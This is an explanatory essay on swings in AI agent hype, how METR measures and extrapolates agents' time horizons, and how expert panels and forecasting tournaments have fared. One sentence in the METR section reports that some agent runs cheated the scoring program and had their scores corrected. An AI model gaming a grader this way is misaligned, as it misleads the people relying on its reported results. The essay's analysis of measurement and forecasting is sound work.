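Opinion about AI agents has swung several times in less than four years. The first wave of excitement came in spring 2023 with AutoGPT, a free program that gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a goal and let it plan and carry out one step after another. Programmers took it up quickly but soon found that it often got stuck in loops without finishing the job.

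By August 2024 doubts had spread to generative AI as a whole. In *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal*, Goldman (2024) wrote in Fortune that generative AI's fall would be painful but "not a bad thing". The Economist published its article on lost hype the same summer. That December OpenAI announced o3, which scored far higher on FrontierMath than any earlier model.

Enthusiasm returned, and many people in the industry called 2025 "the year of agents". On 5 August Gartner named AI agents one of the two fastest-advancing technologies on its AI chart and placed them at the Peak of Inflated Expectations. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5. Many users were disappointed, and some commentators took the model as a sign that progress was stalling, although its measured time horizon was longer than any earlier model's.

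In October Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, said "the decade of agents" would be a better name than the year of agents. He thought agents were already impressive but that fixing their weaknesses, such as their inability to keep learning from experience, would take about ten years. In November Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, the model with a time horizon of nearly five hours. Its release was consistent with Karpathy's forecast, because he was talking about agents good enough to be employed like a colleague, a much higher standard than succeeding at half of a set of test tasks.

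Alarm about powerful AI returned in 2026, and among businesses it was mostly about control and cost. In October, Gartner wrote that the defining question for companies had changed from whether they could build with AI to whether they could account for what their AI was doing and what it cost. *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* still placed agentic AI, Gartner's term for the technology behind agents, at the Peak of Inflated Expectations.

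These swings fit the curve badly. Gartner's model has one peak and one trough, but expectations of AI fell after AutoGPT, again in the summer of 2024 and again in the autumn of 2025, and Gartner's 2026 chart still put agents at the top. These may turn out to have been small dips before the real fall, but one could say the same about any dip at the time, so the curve is of little use as a forecast.

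Most of this evidence consists of headlines and remarks, which overrepresent people with strong views. Surveys show that optimism and disappointment can coexist. In a Gartner survey published in October 2025, 45% of marketing-technology leaders who were testing or using agents said that vendors' agents fell short of the promised performance, yet 89% expected significant benefits from their own projects.

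### Gartner's forecast of cancelled projects

In June 2025 Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Anushree Verma, a Gartner analyst, said most of the projects were early experiments "mostly driven by hype". Gartner also accused many vendors of "agent washing", or relabelling chatbots and older automation tools as agents. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors claiming to sell agentic AI were genuine.

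Gartner repeated the forecast in October 2026, and it has about thirteen months left to run. It will be hard to score because Gartner's announcement gave no probability and no rule for counting. "More than 40%" would be correct whether 41% or 95% of projects were cancelled. It is also unclear whether the 40% refers to projects that existed in June 2025 or to all those begun by the end of 2027, and whether a company that replaces one agent with a better one has cancelled a project.

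Even a clear count of cancellations would be weak evidence of what real agents can do if many so-called agents are relabelled chatbots. Companies also abandon many trials of new software of all kinds, so one would need to know the usual rate before treating 40% as a sign of failure.

Gartner's forecasts of adoption raise a similar problem. The June announcement predicted that 33% of business software applications would include agentic AI by 2028, up from less than 1% in 2024. Two months later, Gartner predicted that 40% of business applications would have task-specific AI agents built in by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. Both forecasts can come true only if the share falls after 2026 or "agentic AI" is a narrower category than "task-specific AI agents". Whether the second forecast comes true will depend on which products count as agents.

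### Whether progress slowed when the mood fell

The word "hype" covers four things that are useful to separate: what people expect of AI, how much money they invest in it, how well it does on tests, and how many organisations use it. The table shows what happened to investment, test results and use when expectations fell.

| Fall in expectations | Investment | Measured ability | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
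| 1970s | DARPA ended its speech programme and moved money out of robotics | IBM and others went on improving speech recognition | Few products existed |
| Late 1980s and 1990s | Rose until at least 1988 in federal budgets, while companies found expert systems too costly | Dictation software went from 5,000 words of continuous speech in 1990 to 23,000 in 1997 | More than 12,000 expert systems were in use in the late 1990s |
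| August 2024 and autumn 2025 | Still strong in October 2026, according to Gartner | Large gains within months of each fall | 17% of organisations had deployed agents, according to Gartner's 2026 survey |

When optimism about AI fell in these cases, measured ability did not reliably fall with it. The clearest example is speech recognition, which improved through both AI winters. In the late 1970s, an IBM program with a 1,000-word vocabulary needed about an hour to decode one sentence. In 1997, Dragon Systems, founded by two of the researchers behind that program, sold software that transcribed ordinary continuous speech on a personal computer.

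Pessimism about AI was sometimes a fair judgement on a particular method. Critics of expert systems were right that the programs were brittle and expensive to maintain. But some people wrongly concluded that AI as a whole had stalled, when other researchers were developing neural networks, the basis of today's AI, under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition".

Mood can still affect progress through funding. Speech recognition improved in the 1990s partly because DARPA kept funding it, while SRI, a Californian research institute that had committed heavily to robotics, suffered when the agency moved its money elsewhere. No one knows how much faster robotics would have advanced with steady funding. The drops in enthusiasm in 2024 and 2025 were too short to test this effect, because investment stayed strong. A few months of bad headlines did not slow measured progress, but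 today's models are very expensive to train, so a slump long enough to make investors withdraw could.

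## How far can the trend in agents' task length be trusted?

The most closely watched measure of agents' progress has been a chart from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. The chart plots each leading model's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale, against its release date. The points lie close to a straight line, so the time horizon has grown exponentially. Forecasters extend the line to predict what agents will be able to do a year or more from now. Whether they should depends on how accurate the points are and whether the line will stay straight.

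### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, 228 of them in the version it introduced in January 2026. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result as a success or a failure.

METR then times skilled people on the tasks. According to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. Each task typically gets about four human attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person took two hours and another took eight, the length is four hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no valid human time for 29% of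 the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

Next, METR runs each agent six times on every task, with no human help and with limits on time and the amount of text the model can process. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring program and correct those scores.

METR then fits a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the task's length in human time and p is the probability that the agent completes it. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. α is higher for more capable agents, and β sets how fast the odds fall as tasks get longer. At the 50% time horizon the odds are even, so the left side is zero and t = 2^(α/β). At the 80% time horizon the odds are four to one, so t = 2^((α − log 4)/β).

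The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that METR first estimated the model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. Those two points imply a slope, β, of about 0.41, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third. The fitted curve predicts that the model succeeds at about 71% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks. Because the curve is shallow, a "five-hour" agent still fails at many tasks much shorter than five hours and completes many that are much longer.

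Finally, METR draws a straight line through the logarithms of the leading models' horizons, plotted against release date. The slope gives the doubling time.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. It describes the method's logistic curve as a convenient form that does not explain how a model's reasoning degrades as tasks get harder. A different curve ranked the models very similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude.

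The curve's assumed shape matters more away from the middle, because METR fits only two parameters and can't fit the top and bottom separately. In January 2026 METR noted that an agent that improves on its hardest tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the whole curve becomes flatter. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as older models', but this is weak evidence that agents had stopped becoming more reliable on short tasks.

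### What the number does not mean

A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent runs unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The 50% can also be misread as the agent's chance of success on each task. METR looked at how a GPT-5 agent did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that included the agent's horizon at the time. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole data set. If repeated runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. When an agent has failed at a task, running it again is therefore less likely to succeed than "50%" suggests.

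The time horizon also doesn't measure the share of jobs that AI can do. METR itself gives reasons why an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a professional's day of work. The people it times are new to each task, and an employee who knows the project would often finish sooner. The tasks come mainly from a few technical fields, and METR expects horizons to differ greatly in others. Unlike these tasks, most paid work involves other people and results that no program can score. When METR judged agents' work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically, agents did substantially worse.

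### How the estimates have changed

In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table shows METR's estimates of how the doubling time changed.

| Models in the trend | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
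|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the oldest models, so the first row of the new column reuses their old estimates. In the other rows, the trend got steeper because the estimates for older models fell while those for recent ones rose. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for choosing them.

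The trend's starting date affects the estimated doubling time more than the change of tasks does. On the Time Horizon 1.1 data, the doubling time is 196 days if the trend begins in 2019 and 89 days if it begins in 2024. This is another case of the reference class problem, because the recent period is more relevant to next year's agents but contains fewer models.

On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. METR warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to statistical choices like regularization as agents solved more of the tasks. GPT-5's horizon had been 2 hours 18 minutes on the original tasks and 3 hours 34 minutes on the new ones. In April, after the correction, Lee (2026) gave it as 3 hours in *Why it's getting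 harder to measure AI performance*. GPT-5 was the same model throughout, so these changes came from METR's tasks and statistics.

By then METR had a more serious problem, which was that it was running out of tasks hard enough for the best agents. To estimate an agent's horizon, it needs some tasks that the agent can do and others that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," David Rein of METR wrote. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of those months might be real or a statistical artefact.

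In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the others.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), came out on 20 November. It added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Continued growth on longer tasks is some evidence that the trend was not an artefact of the old task set, but it doesn't show which of the doubling times above best predicts the next few years.

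### Errors in the horizons and errors in the trend

If METR had overestimated the length of every task by a factor of two, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. On a logarithmic chart, the whole line would move up without changing slope. An error changes the doubling time only if it affects early and late models differently.

The distinction explains the main result of *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis that ErnestScribbler published on 29 November 2026. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known. ErnestScribbler allowed for the small number of attempts, for failed attempts, and for tasks that no one completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

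The horizons themselves were much less certain. If all the human times were off by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would be 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since people who gave up would probably have needed longer than those who succeeded. But METR cautions that someone who already knew the project would need less time than the newcomers it hired, which would shorten the horizons. These errors may partly cancel out, but no one knows by how much.

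METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If so, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take an ordinary expert. Its estimates of recent models' horizons would then be too short, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

Critics have also worried about how few tasks support each part of the chart. Goel (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, noted that progress in 2025 took place at horizons of one to four hours, a range with only 14 tasks. Two or three lucky successes could noticeably change a model's position. This is a good reason to ignore small differences between rival models, but chance on 14 tasks could not produce a trend that has lasted for years.

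Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, examined a different assumption. METR's formula implies that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for agents by the same amount. They dropped that assumption and used item-response theory, the statistics behind standardised school tests, which estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the pupils together. Each task gets its own difficulty θ, which they estimated from which agents solved it:

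log(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ, where θ = f(log₂ t) + the task's own deviation

The function f converts human time into difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline for it, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, so that the data could determine its shape. They fitted this statistical model to the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks, then checked its predictions on groups of tasks they had held back. On average, it beat a version of METR's formula on all 12 measures, including the Brier score.

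The curve f turned out to be almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that a half-hour task in METR's set was hardly harder for an AI model than a two-minute one. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart. This mainly affects models from the GPT-4 period. For the strongest models, the paper's method and METR's give nearly the same horizons.

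Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted their estimates of each model's ability without converting them into minutes, the estimates matched METR's horizons almost exactly after rescaling. METR's chart may therefore track the models' general ability on these tasks well, even where its figures in minutes are misleading.

Their warning about the future matters more to forecasters. The tasks they studied take people up to about 30 hours, and they see no reason for difficulty to keep rising steadily with human time beyond that. If difficulty levels off again between, say, two days and two weeks, the horizon could jump across that range with little improvement in the models. A steep rise in difficulty would make the horizon appear to stall while the models kept improving.

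### Working out an extrapolation

To extend the trend, a forecaster needs a starting horizon H and a doubling time d:

Horizon after t months = H × 2^(t/d)

The table starts from 5 hours, roughly Opus 4.5's time horizon at the end of 2025. Its shortest doubling time, 3.6 months, is midway between those that Time Horizon 1.1 gave for models since 2023 and since 2024.

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years | After three years |
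|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 16 hours | 54 hours | 177 hours |
| 4 months | 40 hours | 320 hours | 2,560 hours |
| 3.6 months | 50 hours | 508 hours | 5,120 hours |

The task lengths predicted by the slowest and fastest paces differ by a factor of three after one year and 29 after three years. By then, the predicted task is a month of full-time work at the slowest pace and about two and a half years of it at the fastest.

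An error in the starting point, by contrast, stays proportionally the same over time. If the true horizon were 2.3 times as long as 5 hours, every figure in the table would be 2.3 times as large. At four-month doublings, agents would reach any given horizon about five months sooner. That still makes a one-year forecast imprecise. Time Horizon 1.1 gave Opus 4.5 a confidence interval from just under 3 hours to just over 12, and with four-month doublings that range becomes 23 to 97 hours a year later.

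The calculation also assumes that the doubling time stays constant, which can't be settled from past data. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. All four fit the past data equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR prefers an exponential because it fitted the data for models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR has seen no slowdown, but it points out that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. The chart is therefore unlikely to show a slowdown long before growth levels off.

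Some evidence suggests that progress could speed up. METR spent more than two months in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that by October the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the company's research. METR considered a speedup of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and allowed that the earlier pace might have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that judgement.

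Task length may stop being a meaningful measure beyond a certain point. An hour of debugging is almost impossible to split among several people, but most projects that would take one person a year can be divided among a team. METR does not count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because they can be divided in the same way. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, an agent that can reliably do two weeks of work might manage much larger projects by dividing them up. Its time horizon could then rise very suddenly, and a forecast of "5,120 hours" would mean little.

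### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, published a forecast using this kind of reasoning. Opus 4.5 then had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. The trend since 2019, a little less than two doublings a year, implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra set the median higher, at 24 hours, because recent growth might be faster than that trend. The 20th percentile was about 15 hours and the 80th about 40.

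Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already seemed "much too conservative". Opus 4.6 had come out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching 24 hours by December would take only one more doubling in ten months. Even at the slow trend of doubling every seven months, the horizon would grow from 12 hours to about 32 by then.

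Because the 12-hour estimate was so uncertain, Cotra also looked at the tasks directly. The data set had 19 software tasks of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a compiler, well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

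The original tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so they cannot show whether this year's best models have reached 24 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique from November 2026, reproduces an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd based this on scores from Anthropic's internal index of model ability. If the estimate is about right, Cotra's median was too low, though the result is still within Cotra's January range, and the revised guess of more than 100 hours would be too high. If the horizon has instead doubled every 3.6 months from 5 hours, it is near 50 hours and above Cotra's 80th percentile.

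The January range is close to the results of extrapolating the competing trends. Starting from 5 hours, seven-month doublings over a year give 16 hours and four-month doublings give 40, so Cotra in effect gave the faster trend about a one-in-five chance of being matched or exceeded. That was defensible in January, when METR's own figures for the doubling time ranged from 89 to 196 days. Cotra's main error was giving too much weight to the older, slower period. One forecast is weak evidence about calibration, but this one shows how much a one-year forecast depends on the choice of trend.

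### Tasks that need judgment

All these estimates use tasks that a program can score, and agents may be improving faster on those tasks than on others. Companies train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer quickly. A computer cannot quickly check whether a research direction is promising, and the results may take months to appear.

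METR included some tasks of the second kind in its November update. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another exercise, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and said a fuller understanding would need much more work. Two exercises can't show how wide the gap is, or whether it is closing. They also didn't measure success rates at different task lengths, so forecasters have no trend to extrapolate for tasks of this kind.

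A similar gap appears inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that even in October, the company's agents completed only 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks on their own. At the end of 2025, Opus 4.5 was already estimated to complete a larger share of METR's tasks of that length.

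## How accurate have expert panels and forecasting tournaments been?

Cotra's forecast was one person's judgement, but since 2021 several organisations have asked dozens or even thousands of people the same questions about what would happen in AI by specific dates. Enough of those dates have passed to show which groups were too cautious, which were too bold, and on what subjects.

### Steinhardt's contest

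In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four tests by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the tests were MATH, which consists of problems from mathematics competitions for school pupils, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other two tested whether AI could recognise actions in videos and classify images altered to fool it. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters according to their accuracy.

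| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. When the contest began, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. Google published Minerva, a language model that scored 50.3%, on the day the question closed. The error would have looked much smaller if Google had published a day later, but the forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, so their forecast was about three years too late either way.

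The contest's design may explain some of the error. Prizes averaged about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which faced no such limit. Minerva's 2022 score on MATH was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's distribution for 2026.

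Steinhardt then made forecasts for June 2023. Steinhardt (2023) reported in *AI forecasting two years in* that the best MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast distribution and the best MMLU score at the 66th, both well within the expected range. Metaculus users did slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters again missed MMLU badly, with a median forecast of 72.5%, although Steinhardt had estimated that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%.

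Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd and the forecasts made in July 2022 about equal at the top. The AI experts in a tournament held that year came next, followed by the tournament's superforecasters (people chosen for their strong record in earlier forecasting contests) and then the Hypermind forecasters, who came last. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites the ranking in arguing that researchers should track accuracy by type of forecaster. The ranking is a weak guide to whom to trust because it rests on two tests. The tournament also had no questions about 2023, so Steinhardt had to judge its participants by comparing their 2024 forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus.

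### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they went through four stages of discussion, with incentives both to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

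The Forecasting Research Institute later calculated the probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred. Three of the four questions were about the tests MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, the last of which consists of questions about long passages of text. The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
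|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these figures are read as the chance of a result at least that good, about half of a calibrated group's figures should be above 50%, but all eight are below it. Four questions is a small sample, and one general advance in language models could have caused all four surprises. Even so, events to which a calibrated group gives a 2.3% chance should happen only about once in 43 times.

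The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but perhaps not because they understood it better. In climate technology, the median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

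Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the "no-change" algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm.

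The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views on long-term risks deserve more trust, but they found no meaningful correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The next large group of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

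### The AI Digest surveys

The AI Digest survey for 2025 drew its 421 participants mainly from social media and a newsletter. Most of those with experience in AI had five years or less. Half the participants expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

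The table combines two sets of figures from Epoch AI. The last column covers the minority of participants who gave an 80% interval with their forecast.

| Question | Value given to forecasters | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
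| Cybench, a test of hacking skills | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

Pooled across the five tests, about 81% of the crowd's intervals contained the result, almost exactly the share expected if the crowd was well calibrated. On the other two questions, which were about money and public opinion, only about 65% did, so the crowd was overconfident. Epoch AI published the OSWorld share before correcting the OSWorld result, so that share may be slightly off.

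The FrontierMath forecast was so accurate partly because of luck. OpenAI announced o3 during the survey, which ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. The median forecast was about 30 percentage points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. These errors nearly cancelled out in the overall median.

SWE-bench Verified was the only test on which the median was too high. The 71.7% reported for o3 probably encouraged high forecasts, but the model had been allowed several attempts at each problem. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) explains that the survey counted only single attempts, because a human engineer can't see the hidden tests that decide which attempt is right. Under that rule, the best score at the end of December 2024 was 62%. AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress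 published in 2025, also overestimated scores on this test. It predicted 85% by the middle of that year, but the best score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

The organisers told participants that the best score on Cybench was 35%, unaware that an American government institute had already measured OpenAI's o1 model at 45%. The median forecast was a rise of 27 points, to 62%. The same rise from 45% would have given 72%, halving the error. Epoch AI adds that many participants thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

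The revenue question also used an outdated baseline. Its $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's figure for August 2024, but by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct baseline. The outdated figure therefore explains roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was nearly fivefold.

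There was also a dispute over how to score one of OpenAI's risk ratings. In spring 2025 AI Digest planned to leave the question on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons unresolved, because OpenAI had redefined that category, but the final results count it as a yes. If the organisers had kept to their plan, the Brier score for the risk ratings would have been 0.14 instead of 0.26, and the same forecasts would have looked clearly better than chance.

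Participants' accuracy did not depend much on how soon they expected machines to surpass people. Those who expected this by 2030 predicted test scores slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but the difference was well within the range of chance. This weakens an inference that the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* presents as naive, that AI seems on track for 2030 because the participants' median date was 2030 and they were about right on test scores. Participants with later dates were about as accurate, so people can agree about next year's test scores while disagreeing about what they imply.

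Three members of the AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 scenario, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 ranked forecasters. That is a good record for people who expect very fast progress, but only staff who agreed to be named are listed.

The 2026 edition closed on 25 January and covers test scores, revenue, public opinion and uplift, which is how many times as fast people work with AI as without it. Its outcomes are due at the end of December, so nobody can score it yet. The uplift result may depend heavily on who measures it. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) cites a METR study in which programmers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, and a survey of Anthropic's staff that gave an average of 4 times. METR thought its own figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

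### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a three-year panel that regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Because many of the same people answer each time, the panel can show how individuals change their minds.

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. However, the set had only 15 hard problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones, so the advance over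 what AI could already do was smaller than the scores suggest. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of 15 by chance about one time in twenty.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

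The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours almost exactly matches the slow trend. Starting from 1.5 hours in late April, a horizon that doubles every seven months reaches 3.5 hours by the end of December, while one that doubles every four months reaches 6.4. The panel thus chose the slow trend, as Cotra had in a January forecast that already looked too low by March. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the public in 2037. Starting from Mythos's level, it would reach eight hours in early 2027 even if it doubled only every seven months.

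The superforecasters expected faster AI progress than the experts on this question, although they had expected slower progress in the 2022 tournament. They also raised their ratings of AI's long-run effects more than the experts did. The panel rated these effects on the statistician Nate Silver's ten-point scale, on which 7 is the technology of a decade and 8 the technology of a century. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average expected rating for 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

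The panel's longest-range forecast to be overtaken by events so far was about mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Experts disagreed widely, with a quarter putting the chance at 30% or less and another quarter at 81% or more. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The 60% forecast counts as reasonably good because it was on the right side of 50%. But if the experts thought each of the 15 years equally likely to bring a first solution, 60% by 2040 implies only a 4% chance for the first year.

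Most experts on the panel still expect artificial general intelligence to take decades. The panel defines it as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional in the top tenth of their field on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that it exists. If they do, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

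Questions about what other panel members will think are easy to misread. Someone who answers "30%" may mean that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario, not that the scenario has a 30% chance of happening. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported answers to one such question, about scenarios for AI progress, as the probability of each scenario. It corrected the report after a critic pointed out the error, according to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

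### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest surveys cover people who publish AI research. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first in a series. Its respondents thought there was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, or by about 2061. The paper noted that studies of political forecasting had found experts worse than crude extrapolation, but argued that AI might be easier to forecast because progress in many technologies has been remarkably regular.

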